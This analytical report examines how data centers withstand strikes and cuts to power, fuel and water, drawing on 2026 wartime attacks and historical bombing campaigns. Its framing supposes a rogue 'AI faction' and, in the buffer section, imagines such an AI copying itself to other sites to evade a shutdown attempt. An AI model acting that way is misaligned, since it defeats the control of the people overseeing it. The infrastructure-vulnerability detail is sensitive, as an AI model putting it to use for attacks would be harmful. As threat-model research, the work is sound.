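Data centers are vulnerable for much the same physical reasons everywhere. Most stand above ground, are hard to conceal and take a lot of money and labor to rebuild. The Associated Press calls them "even softer targets" than oil refineries and warehouses. The sums invested are not always enormous, though. Nhamo reports that, according to the local administration, Yandex had invested about $75 million in the Sasovo site over eleven years.

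The attackers' aims are less certain. RUSI suggests three plausible motives for Iran: to harm Gulf states and American companies, to affect or learn about military computing, and to disrupt daily life so that people felt the effects of the war. The strikes could have served all three.

Disrupting military operations directly looks like the weakest explanation for the strikes. An Iranian news agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out what role such centers play in supporting the enemy, but RUSI and Amazon both attribute the damage there to a nearby strike. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the buildings it hit. The UN's disarmament research institute found no public information on whether those buildings were contributing to military operations (*Clouds of war*, UNIDIR, 2026).

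Iran had more to gain from sending a message, and attacking an American company's data centers was a way to threaten every company that works with the US military. An outage on the Emirati power grid would have been a vaguer threat and would have harmed many more people who had no connection to those companies.

Russia gave a military reason for its strikes in Ukraine but no evidence for it. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, instead thinks Russia is looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms" amid setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

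Ukraine called its own strikes retaliation in kind. Benson also places them in a wider campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's largest businesses. The intended target at Sasovo is somewhat uncertain, because the data center occupied a converted part of a machine-tool plant and Ukraine may have been aiming at the factory. But Ukraine struck two more Yandex sites within three days, so it was probably targeting the data centers.

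A government that wants to answer an attack on its data centers without appearing to escalate will strike the other side's data centers, even if a substation would cost less to attack. Expected denial per unit of cost can't explain that choice, because the government is also trying to send a signal.

No attacker in these cases is known to have been trying to stop an AI project. Russia attacked data centers in addition to Ukraine's power grid, which it was bombing throughout this period. The strikes therefore show that states can hit data centers and sometimes want to, but not that a state would choose them over power, water or chip supplies if its only goal were to deny a rival compute.

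Other governments have noticed the results of these attacks, whatever the motives behind them. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects data centers to be seen as effective and legitimate strategic targets from now on, including in conflicts short of war.

### Harm to bystanders

The attacks hurt the public even though they spared the power grid. Besides the failed payments and taxis, the Yandex strikes disrupted continuous glucose monitoring services used by people with diabetes and caused problems for an airport. One customer who kept all their money with Yandex's payment service complained, "I have no money for food." Russian courts reportedly postponed hearings. In Ukraine, the strikes interfered with air-raid warnings on mobile phones, according to the foreign minister.

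Losing a data center disrupts fewer kinds of services than a blackout does. A blackout stops water pumps, heating, elevators, traffic lights and home medical equipment, and soon payments and communications too, once batteries run down. A data center outage mostly affects payments, communications and other information services. People can replace some of these with cash, a phone call or another company's app, but few households have another source of electricity.

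A data center outage can also reach further than a blackout, which affects everyone in one area, because the data center's customers can be anywhere. After the Yandex strikes, people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food, and there were similar problems in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. The outage can last longer too. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours, but Yandex still had not restored its services four days after the first strike.

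A blackout is probably much deadlier per day than a data center outage, judging by estimates of excess deaths in Spain in 2025. The deaths in Kyiv on 25 September came from the strike itself, and three of the four victims were in a parking lot outside the building. Nobody knows how many people, if any, died in these wars because a data center outage cut off a glucose reading or an air-raid warning, so better data could change the comparison. The harm from smoke and chemicals released by burning servers and batteries is also unknown. CEOBS warns that data centers often stand in populated areas and that the pollution risk is poorly understood.

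Both kinds of harm would usually be smaller at a site that only trains AI models. A remote campus has few neighbors, and interrupting a training run doesn't stop customers' payments. The worst cases of 2026 involved downtown office buildings and companies that much of a country relied on in daily life. A strike on the halls would do the same kind of harm if an AI faction's compute sat in shared cloud data centers, but it could well be the option that hurt bystanders least if the compute sat on a dedicated campus.

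### Ordinary and hardened halls

Ordinary data halls are not hard targets for a state with drones or missiles. One company was hit three times in four days despite air defenses near the sites, which is hard to reconcile with a low p. It isn't clear why those defenses failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia has too large an area to cover and too few defenses.

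The buildings were also unlikely to stop drones or missiles that got past the air defenses. UNIDIR writes that companies did not plan commercial data centers with military threats in mind, and that securing the largest ones against physical attack would be extremely expensive. Their fences, access controls and cameras are meant to stop spies and saboteurs on the ground. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks. Meduza takes this as a sign that Yandex had not designed its sites to withstand them.

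None of the 2026 strikes is known to have hit a data hall that its owner had buried or armored, so the premise is untested for hardened halls, and there is no evidence about how much hardening lowers p or shortens R. Very few such halls exist, although the UAE has begun to consider putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. For now, the strength of a hall's walls gives an attacker with missiles no reason to choose an upstream target instead.

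Fences and guards are a real obstacle to an attacker without missiles or drones. In October 2026 someone tried and failed to set fire to a data center site in Vilnius, Lithuania, probably to destroy Starlink satellite equipment there. One failed attempt proves little, but it is consistent with ordinary security working better against ground attacks than air attacks.

In April 2024, a Ukrainian hacking group and Ukraine's security service took down a Russian data center, OwenCloud, in a cyberattack and destroyed 300 terabytes of data, according to a Kyiv Independent report cited by War on the Rocks. The attack disrupted operations at Russian aerospace, energy and telecom companies without damaging the building. This is the closest case to an attack by an AI faction that can act only through computer networks. Such an attack wouldn't normally destroy the chips, so R would be the time the owner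 needs to rebuild its software and data from backups, which could be days for a well-prepared company. An AI faction limited to these attacks might therefore have trouble keeping a data center offline, even if it could easily interrupt operations.

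## How long can a data center run when power, fuel or water stops?

Cutting off a data center's outside supplies stops its computing only if repairs take longer than the site's reserves last. When grid power fails, batteries run the site for a few minutes while generators start. The generators can then run for hours or days on fuel stored on site, after which they depend on fuel deliveries.

### From batteries to fuel deliveries

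An engineer who designs these systems describes the first moments in the trade magazine POWER. When the grid falters, an electronic switch reacts within a fraction of one alternating-current cycle, which lasts a sixtieth of a second in the United States. The uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with its own electronics, takes over without the computers losing any work, and the generators receive a signal to start.

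A data center's backup batteries last between 2 and 10 minutes, according to the electrical equipment maker ABB. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which supplies power until a diesel engine starts. Either way, the site goes down within minutes if the generators don't start.

Published figures for data centers' stored fuel vary. Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart* lists 12 hours for Tier II, the second-lowest of four common grades of reliability. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The nine major steps of designing generator fuel systems* gives 24 hours or more as the usual expectation, and ABB gives 24 to 72 hours. Generators for emergency systems in ordinary buildings typically need only two hours of fuel, so a data center can run longer than most buildings around it.

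Fuel deliveries extend these times. If trucks bring fuel at a fraction d of the generators' burn rate, a site with T hours of fuel in its tanks lasts T / (1 − d) hours. With 48 hours of fuel and deliveries at half the burn rate, it lasts 96 hours. If deliveries match the burn rate, it can run until the engines need maintenance.

At the largest AI sites, diesel deliveries probably couldn't keep up with demand. A liter of diesel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity. If a campus that needs 1,240 megawatts had enough generators to carry its full load, they would burn over 7 million liters a day, or more than 200 tanker loads.

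A war can also make fuel scarce far from the fighting. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that the conflicts in the Middle East raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere.

### Two power disturbances in Virginia

On the evening of July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line in Virginia, and the voltage nearby dipped several times in quick succession, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid simultaneously, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the data centers' own controls had switched them to backup power and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

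Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event* that the switch to backup power involved about 60 separate connections, each carrying between 2 and 85 megawatts. Many of the sites had controls that count voltage dips and, after several, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours, even though the grid could have supplied it.

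A larger disturbance followed on July 22, 2026, when data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power after a mechanical failure on another Virginia line (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). That was nearly 4% of all demand on the PJM grid, which covers much of the eastern United States. The data centers left the grid in two waves, because the sudden loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage enough to make others disconnect. According to preliminary findings from the local utility, they were back on the grid within 30 minutes.

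These data centers lost little or no compute when a single line failed, so an attacker who cut one would probably have achieved nothing against them. The sudden drop in their demand disturbed the public grid instead. When so much demand disappears at once, frequency and voltage rise, and operators have to cut generation quickly to avoid damage. They did this both times without significant harm to reliability.

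Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, called the data centers "too sensitive" and said they were disconnecting too early. US regulators have ordered NERC to file its first mandatory standards for such sites by the end of 2026. Rules on which disturbances a site must stay connected through should follow in 2027. Tighter rules would make the grid safer but would also require data centers to tolerate somewhat poorer power quality before disconnecting.

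Neither event lasted long enough to test fuel supplies.

### Ten hours without a grid

The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was a better test. Together, the two countries had almost 200 data centers. Most of the operators who spoke to the trade publication DCD said their generators took over without interrupting service (*How did Iberian operators fare in the great power cut?*, 2025).

Operators have an obvious reason to report success, but independent measurements mostly support their claims. In *When the Lights Went Out*, Hohlfeld summarizes a study of four large internet exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Traffic fell by 33% to 70% within minutes as millions of users lost power, then held at about its usual overnight level, with the core equipment still running.

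In the one serious failure, diesel generators at a major data center began to fail hours into the blackout, and parts of the building lost power. This disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout had. Generators can fail before the fuel runs out, so a 48-hour fuel supply is only an upper limit on how long a site can run without grid power.

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) reports that fuel deliveries were difficult because filling stations had no power, traffic lights were out and tanker trucks were stuck in traffic. Some generators ran out of fuel. At a small data center in Madrid with a single generator, staff took fuel from employees' cars and had 20 minutes of fuel left when power returned. A public water company needed a police escort to get its tanker through.

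A long blackout therefore cuts deliveries just when data centers start to need them, so d is likely to be much lower than a delivery contract suggests. Hospitals and water utilities need the same trucks. Power came back within 18 hours even in the slowest areas, and most large sites had enough fuel to last longer than that. A blackout of four or five days would have been much harder to get through.

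### AI sites may have less backup

A cloud company promises its customers continuous service, so it installs backup generators. A company training an AI model can tolerate interruptions better. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes an AI data center design with no on-site generators or uninterruptible power supply for its AI chips. Microsoft instead relies on a very reliable grid connection and aims for 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year.

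A blackout that a traditional cloud site would keep running through on diesel would stop chips in such a design almost immediately. If other developers copy the design, an upstream attack would disrupt AI more than the record of cloud sites suggests, although the outage would still end when the grid came back.

A training run that stops suddenly loses the work done since its last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of everything needed to resume training, including the model's weights and the internal state of the training algorithm. Large training runs have to cope with sudden stops even without an attack. *MoFa* (2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 chips, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

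Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is

T<sub>opt</sub> = √(2δM)

where δ is the time it takes to save and M is the average time between failures. Suppose saving takes one minute. With a failure every 56 hours, roughly the rate that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured on a cluster of 504 chips, the best interval is about 82 minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, it is about 19 minutes. A stop at a random moment loses half an interval on average, so the largest runs, which fail most often, would lose only about ten minutes of progress to a power cut.

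Actual losses can be higher. The 504-chip cluster saved only about every 2.2 hours during part of its training, and it lost an average of 0.98 hours to each of its 23 abnormal stops. *From Detection to Recovery* and *MoFa* both cover stops in ordinary operation. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), the chips must then load their data and rebuild their connections to each other, which took up to 1,000 seconds in one case with 2,048 chips. A site without batteries could therefore lose more than an hour of training to an outage of a few seconds. In a week-long outage, it would lose about an hour on top of the week itself.

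*Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) summarizes a discussion in which data center operators warned that a developer could lose a model and have to start over if an entire site went down. This could happen only if the developer kept all its checkpoints at the site and lost them too.

The same operators agreed that reliability matters more once a model is serving users. Someone who asks a chatbot a question during an outage gets no answer, and checkpoints don't prevent that. Developers can reduce the problem by running the model at several sites.

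### Moving the work elsewhere

Companies have long used spare capacity at other sites as backup. If n equal sites share a load, each needs spare capacity equal to 1 / (n − 1) of its normal load to cover the failure of any one site. With three sites that is 50%, and with six it is 20%. According to an analysis in BeBeez, operators who adopted this approach mostly kept full backup equipment at each site anyway, so they didn't trust it completely.

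AI developers have little spare capacity to move to. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that demand for AI compute exceeds supply and that only about 1% of data center capacity is available. A developer that loses a site might pause an experiment at another site to keep its most important training run going, but it would still have less compute in total.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working together on a single training job. Spreading a job across sites could make interruptions more likely, because losing any one site would probably stop the whole job. But if the software can resume from a checkpoint with fewer chips, the interruption would be short and the job would then continue more slowly.

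### Cooling and water

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so they overheat quickly if the liquid that cools them stops moving. Microsoft's design allows about 140 kilowatts per rack (a cabinet of servers). If the cooling loop held 100 liters of water for each rack, an invented but plausible figure, the water would warm by about a third of a degree Celsius every second, or 10 degrees in half a minute. The chips would slow down to prevent damage and then switch off.

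*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering firm Cundall, likewise finds that temperatures in dense data centers rise within seconds. Batteries that keep the chips running are of little use unless the pumps also have backup power. Cundall has seen cases in Sydney where the water grew so hot that the chillers, the machines that cool it, shut down again minutes after restarting. When this happens, the computing outage lasts longer than the power outage that caused it.

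Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends tanks of cool water to cover such gaps. Under the same assumptions, covering ten minutes would take about 2,000 liters per rack. These tanks give the generators and chillers time to start, but no practical tank could absorb a large site's heat for days.

Losing the town's water supply is a slower problem because the pumps still circulate the liquid, but a site with cooling towers has to replace the water that evaporates. American Security Project puts the needs of large facilities at up to 5 million gallons a day. At that rate, storing one day's supply would take between seven and eight Olympic swimming pools. The median site would need about one pool for a very hot day.

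When the stored water runs out, operators can bring in more by truck, switch to dry cooling if they have it, or run fewer chips. In cool weather they may hardly need to evaporate water. An attack on the water supply would therefore tend to slow an evaporatively cooled site before stopping it. Residents who lost the same supply would have no running water for drinking or flushing toilets.

Some new AI sites barely depend on the local water supply. Microsoft's design fills its cooling loop once, with about as much water as 20 homes use in a year, and is meant to keep the same water for more than six years. Chillers release the heat without evaporating water. The newest servers tolerate warmer coolant, up to 45°C according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Outdoor air is almost always cooler than that, so fans could remove much of the heat without evaporation or chillers.

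A site that combines a closed indoor loop with cooling towers still needs a steady supply of water. If the whole cooling system is closed, cutting off the water would harm the town but have almost no effect on the data center as long as the loop stayed intact.

### Sites with their own gas plants

A gas plant on campus protects a data center from grid failures, but the plant itself has to be reliable. According to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), the US grid has delivered power 99.93% of the time over the last ten years, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. Matching that with a few large turbines is difficult because losing one removes a large share of the supply. Many small units are easier to back up with spares, but they need more maintenance.

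Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that one off-grid site lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and kept running on diesel generators, though neighbors complained of noise and burning lungs. A much larger AI campus reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with its power and cooling equipment.

Gas is also a poor reserve. Unlike diesel, it can't be stored on site, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers' Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace—and Problematic*. A company could in principle keep liquefied gas in insulated tanks, but a day's supply for a gigawatt campus would require its own industrial facility. If the pipeline supply stops, a site without diesel or a grid connection will go down soon afterward.

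Developers of some very large projects plan dedicated pipelines. The Modern War Institute article mentions a proposed campus in rural Utah with its own pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. Damage to such a pipeline would affect only the campus, but the shared trunk lines that feed it may also supply homes, whose demand for heating gas peaks in cold weather. In a shortage, the curtailment order would determine whether the homes or the power station kept their gas.

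A data center with both grid power and its own gas generators is much harder to shut down than one with only one of them. Pandey and colleagues describe a common plan in which a developer starts on its own generators and keeps them as backup once it connects to the grid. An attacker would then have to cut both supplies at once, unless both depended on the same gas. In many regions they do, because gas plants also supply the grid.

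### Repairs and replacements

Restoration times vary far more than buffer times. The table gives the usual wait for a repair or replacement and some ways to shorten it.

| What is lost | Repair or replacement | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| One transmission line | Typically days | Other lines carry the power, often at once |
| A whole regional grid, undamaged | Up to 18 hours in Spain and Portugal in 2025 | Generators on site |
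| A large transformer | Two to four years from order to delivery | A spare, a second transformer or rented generators |
| Gas turbines on site | One to three years from order to delivery | Rented turbines, sometimes within weeks |
| A data hall | Four months at the very fastest, often much longer | Moving surviving chips to another building |

Large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, have become very hard to buy. Average waiting times rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market give rise to high power transformer lead times*. By the second quarter of 2025, the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey reported by POWER. In May 2026, pv magazine cited analysts who put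 the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Data centers contribute to the delays by competing with utilities for the same factory slots.

These figures measure how long a new order takes, and a site could get its power back sooner. A utility may have a spare transformer in storage, and a large campus may have enough transformers to keep running without one of them. A company building a new campus could take a transformer from there. With a suitable spare, restoration might take days or weeks, mostly for transport and installation. Without a spare or any other workaround, a site that waited 128 weeks for a new transformer would be down for about 900 days, three times as long as the invented data hall.

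A developer that loses power could also rent generators. xAI brought a large cluster online in 2024 with truck-mounted turbines and engines, without waiting for the grid. Small turbines of the kind it used produce 16 megawatts each and take only weeks to install. But a 1,240-megawatt campus would need nearly 80 of them, and manufacturers have already sold much of their future output. A developer might restore power to part of a campus this way, enough to keep its most important work going.

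The best case for rebuilding a hall is four months, the time xAI took to build its 100,000-chip cluster at great expense and with the chips available. Amazon's damaged Gulf sites are taking at least twice as long. An owner that has to replace the electrical equipment waits in some of the same queues as a utility. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports an average wait of 44 weeks for switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. At that average, the hall could not start running for about ten months, even if the building and new chips were ready sooner.

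### When does the loss outlast the buffer?

A well-equipped cloud site can usually keep running after losing one power line, or even the whole grid for a day, and its users may notice nothing. It risks going down if repairs take longer than its stored fuel lasts, which is about one to three days, though fuel deliveries may keep it running longer. An AI site without generators goes down immediately but recovers soon after the power returns.

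An operator can make stored fuel last longer by reducing the load. Ignoring losses in the generators and cooling, fuel for 48 hours at full load would last about eight days at a quarter of the load. The total amount of computing stays the same, but the operator can reserve it for the most important work. An AI faction might use those days to keep its most important systems running while it copied itself to other sites, so the attacker would not get the sudden halt it wanted.

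Buffers hardly matter in outages that last many months. Three days of fuel cover a third of one percent of a 900-day outage. Recovery then depends on whether the owner has a spare transformer, a second source of power or room for its chips elsewhere.

The supplies that serve the most people, such as a regional grid, usually have many alternative routes and repair teams ready. The losses that are hardest to work around tend to be closer to the data center, where a single piece of equipment may carry the whole load and few other people depend on it. This weakens the case that an attacker would target the supplies the public needs most. The main exception is a shortage that affects everyone for weeks, such as one caused by widespread damage to power plants or a prolonged loss of gas. Spare equipment and stored diesel would then not be enough to keep a large campus running, and the public would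 be short of the same supplies.

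## Have attacks on power and fuel stopped the users they were aimed at?

When an attack leaves a region short of electricity, the order in which grid operators cut off customers largely determines whether the attack shuts down a data center or only cuts power to the homes and businesses around it.

### Who loses power first

Suppose a region uses 10 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, 1 GW of it for compute, and an attack removes 5 GW of supply.

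- If the operator cuts compute last, compute loses nothing and everyone else loses 5 of their 9 GW, or 56%.
- If the operator cuts everyone in proportion, compute and the other users each lose half.
- If the operator cuts compute first, compute loses everything and everyone else loses 4 of their 9 GW, or 44%.

In the third case, the attacker did five times as much damage as it needed to, because removing 1 GW would have shut down the compute without affecting other users.

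The order also determines how much damage an attacker must do to reach a given goal, such as taking half of the compute offline.

| Curtailment order | Supply the attacker must remove | Loss to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 0.5 GW | None |
| In proportion | 5 GW | 4.5 GW |
| Compute last | 9.5 GW | 9 GW, which is all they use |

Under the last of these orders, an attacker has to remove 19 times as much supply as under the first, and blacks out the whole region before affecting any compute.

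Unlike the grid in this example, most real grids have spare capacity, so the first losses may not cause a shortage. A data center with backup generators can also keep computing for hours or days after the grid operator disconnects it, so cutting it off first in a short emergency does its owner little harm and leaves more power for everyone else. If the damage is to the equipment that connects one site to the grid, the order in which the operator cuts users off makes no difference to that site.

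### The rules in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, requires utilities to be able to disconnect certain customers when the grid operator orders emergency power cuts. The rule applies to customers that take power directly from the high-voltage network and were connected after the end of 2025, except critical industrial users and critical natural gas facilities. When the governor signed the law, Utility Dive summarized it as requiring data centers and other large, non-critical users to accept being cut off.

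A second rule covers new large sites, normally those above 75 megawatts, that have enough backup generation to meet at least half their demand. Once the operator has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can order these sites to start their generators or reduce their load. The law also creates a voluntary program that pays large users to cut demand. Because they get at least 24 hours' notice, the program works for a forecast storm but is too slow for a surprise attack.

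The law allows the operator to cut power to data centers before it cuts power to households but does not require it to, and the disconnection rule does not cover older sites.

Texas has set stricter terms for some data centers built next to power plants. According to the law firm White & Case, regulators approved one beside a wind farm on the condition that it disconnect completely from the grid, without compensation, when the grid operator orders it to in a transmission emergency. The wind farm must then offer all its available output to the grid. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become a template for similar projects. According to Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*, if a data center moves in beside an existing plant that can run on demand, the plant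 must replace the capacity it takes from the grid or the data center must shut down ahead of an expected emergency.

Texas still wants the data center industry. In September 2026, its regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

### What wartime governments do

These are peacetime rules, and a government at war could quickly replace them. Germany and Japan both gave ministries control over electricity in 1939, according to *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), a study by US Air Force Major Thomas Griffith. Germany cut power to low-priority industries and switched off entire areas. Japan banned electric signs, prohibited the use of elevators in buildings under five floors, and set monthly quotas for less important users.

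American planners expected Germany to protect its war industries by rationing power. Around the start of 1943, they estimated that destroying 29 targets in the Rhine-Ruhr region would remove 57% of its generating capacity. They expected that coal mines would barely be affected, steelworks would get 63% of their normal power, less essential industries would get a quarter, and households would get only the minimum.

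Germany later rationed nitrogen, which both explosives and fertilizer require, along similar lines. Bombing cut monthly output from about 75,000 tons in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a commission that studied the results of the air war, found that Germany kept munitions supplied by taking nitrogen from farmers. Agriculture had received 54% of the total in the previous crop year, and the government planned to cut its share to 25% in the next, then to nothing. This priority protected the munitions plants for months, but by the end of 1944 there was almost no nitrogen left to take from farming, and production of explosives fell.

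A government that considered compute essential to its survival would probably cut its power last too. If the government is willing to cut off a rival AI faction, it can order the utility to do so, and nobody needs to damage the grid. An attack on the grid is therefore most useful against compute that the government wants to keep running, which is likely to be among the last to lose power. A surprise attack may be an exception if it comes while peacetime rules still apply.

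### German oil

The Allied bombing of German oil production did affect the user it was aimed at. Germany got all its aviation gasoline from synthetic plants, which made fuel mostly from coal. Their output of aviation gasoline fell 97%, from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September.

The German air force cut back pilot training and shortened the test runs of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. In early 1945 Germany massed 1,200 tanks at the Vistula River to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks ran out of gasoline and the Soviets overran them.

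The Allied attacks on Germany's fuel took time to work and had to be repeated many times. Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months after consumption overtook production in May 1944, which supports Eisenhower's doubt that an oil campaign would weaken German forces within a month of the invasion. Germany also repaired its plants quickly. Leuna, the largest synthetic fuel plant, was partly working again about ten days after the first attack, and after two attacks in July it restarted within two or three days. The Allies held its average output to 9% of capacity, but this took 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights over a year.

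The campaign was effective for several reasons. Almost nobody except the air force used aviation fuel, so the government could not make up the shortage by cutting off civilians. Germany had no large supply of any other fuel that aircraft could use. The synthetic fuel plants were too large and complex to split up and move, although Germany put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants.

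The damage spread to factories that depended on the oil plants. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant lost its production because its hydrogen came from the oil plant at Leuna. An industrial user with one supplier and no alternative was about as badly off as if the bombs had hit it directly.

### Electricity from Germany to Iraq

The Allies never made German electricity a priority target. In their first plan, in 1941, they ranked it second only to the German air force and estimated that destroying about 50 power plants would remove 40% of capacity. Later planners dropped it to thirteenth, partly because they believed Germany could easily move power between regions.

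The Strategic Bombing Survey concluded after the war that this belief was wrong. The original estimate had been close, since 45 plants supplied almost 40% of capacity. The system had so little spare capacity that losing a substantial part of it would have seriously damaged war production. Hansell, one of the planners behind the 1941 estimate, thought the loss would also have been catastrophic for civilians.

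Griffith is less sure that it would have shortened the war. Factories owned about 42% of Germany's generating capacity, so destroying half of the public system would have removed little more than a quarter of the total. Most factories also worked a single shift and could have spread their demand over the day. When a shortage in November 1943 forced cuts equal to 8% of peak demand, steel output fell by 20% and nitrogen output by 12.5%, but factories could draw on stockpiles. The larger fall in steel suggests that Germany cut heavy users more than others, perhaps because disconnecting a few of them saves a lot of power, as disconnecting a large data center would.

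The United States did attack electricity in later wars, and it destroyed most of the supply each time.

| Campaign | Loss of supply | What happened to the army or government |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1952 | About 90% of power | Arms kept coming from China and the Soviet Union |
| North Vietnam, 1967 | 85% of generating capacity | Priority users switched to generators |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | Almost 90% of generating capacity | Government and military kept working |
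| Iraq, 1991 | About 97% of generating capacity | Some headquarters kept power, but air defenses had to use backup generators |

In North Korea, aircraft destroyed 11 of 13 generating facilities in four days and blacked out the country for two weeks. Workshops stopped, but the army did not depend on them for most of its weapons. The attack may have done more damage to industry in northeast China, which lost 23% of the electricity it needed that year. There, 30 of 51 important industries missed their production targets. The war still went on for another year.

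North Vietnam prepared about 2,000 portable generators and five underground diesel stations. An official US Air Force study of the 1972 bombing concluded that the little power left probably went to important industrial sites, embassies and selected government buildings. It advised against trying to cut off all power in such campaigns, because every critical part of a government and its armed forces has backup power.

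Iraq is the most disputed case. Its peak demand before the war was just over half of its 9,500-megawatt capacity, so an attacker had to destroy nearly half of the system to cause a general shortage. The coalition reduced the system to less than 300 megawatts with 215 flights, about 1% of all US flights in the war, which took far less effort than the attacks on Leuna.

Griffith saw some of the results as a prisoner of war in Baghdad. Most of the places his captors took him had no electricity, but two intelligence buildings had power. One was an underground headquarters with working lights, heating and ventilation, and the other had its own generator. Water treatment plants and hospitals across the country lost power. He concluded that the attacks may have caused temporary confusion but did not paralyze the leadership.

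Richard Davis disagrees in *Decisive Force*, a study of the Gulf War bombing excerpted by the Danish Peace Academy. He writes that the blackout hampered the government's daily work, and that backup generators gave Iraq's computerized air defenses fluctuating power, which can disrupt sensitive electronics. Both accounts may be right, since backup power can keep a building lit but be too unsteady for its computers. An AI site without battery backup would be more exposed to this problem than an ordinary data center.

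In 1999, NATO dropped carbon fibers on Serbian electrical equipment to short-circuit it, and most of the country lost power on the night of 2 May. Crews restored much of the supply within about a day. NATO repeated the attacks and later in the month also used explosives, which did more lasting damage. In June, Serbia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo, but NATO was also applying several other kinds of pressure, so it is hard to say how much the blackouts contributed.

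### Ukraine since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system every winter since 2022. In 2024, its strikes destroyed about 9 GW of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter, according to UN monitors cited in *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). The proportion is the same as in the 10 GW example. Some cities went without power for 12 hours or more a day even in summer.

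The attacks intensified again in autumn 2026. A strike on the night of 13 October damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without electricity. Russia's largest attack of the year on the energy system, on 3 November, hit 10 regions and stopped three thermal power plants (Culverwell, 2026, *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant*). By mid-November almost 700,000 families had no power (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*).

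Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November, and most regions had scheduled hourly outages. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) says the outages are meant to save power for essential facilities. Households are therefore losing electricity partly because the government has chosen to protect those facilities.

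It is harder to tell whether the army and arms factories kept their power, since governments at war have reason to keep such figures secret. The army has kept fighting through five winters of attacks, which suggests it has the electricity it needs. Industry as a whole has done worse. Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military analyst at RUSI, told ABC News that the strikes were outpacing repairs and disrupting essential services and industries. In October the head of the national grid operator advised businesses as well as households to get their own power sources.

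A data center that the government did not class as essential would be in much the same position as those businesses. Still, grid attacks don't seem to have shut down Ukraine's data centers in general. Russia began bombing the data centers more heavily in September 2026, after nearly four years of attacks on the grid, and would have had less reason to if power cuts had already taken them offline.

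Russia's main target may have been households rather than the army. Joshua Scriven, an investigator quoted in CIR's *Russia’s war on Ukraine’s power grid*, thinks Russia wants to make daily life so hard that Ukraine's government has to divert resources from the war to a humanitarian crisis. If he is right, the attacks have reached the users they were aimed at, though they have not broken Ukraine's will to fight.

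Russia may also be holding back. Rochan Consulting's *Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy CI* notes that Russia has repeatedly stopped short of collapsing the grid, perhaps because it still hopes to control Ukraine and does not want to inherit a country without electricity. An AI faction with no interest in governing territory would lack this reason for restraint.

The campaign does show how an attacker can turn short repairs into long outages. Mukhina reports that repairs around Kyiv take four days and that new strikes arrive while crews are still working. A typical data center stores only one to three days of fuel. The attacks can also be very cheap, as Scriven says that Russia has used drones costing roughly $2,000 each against transformers worth about $3.5 million.

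An attack in October 2025 also temporarily stopped about 60% of Ukraine's gas extraction. In a shortage that severe, homes and gas plants at data centers would compete for the same fuel.

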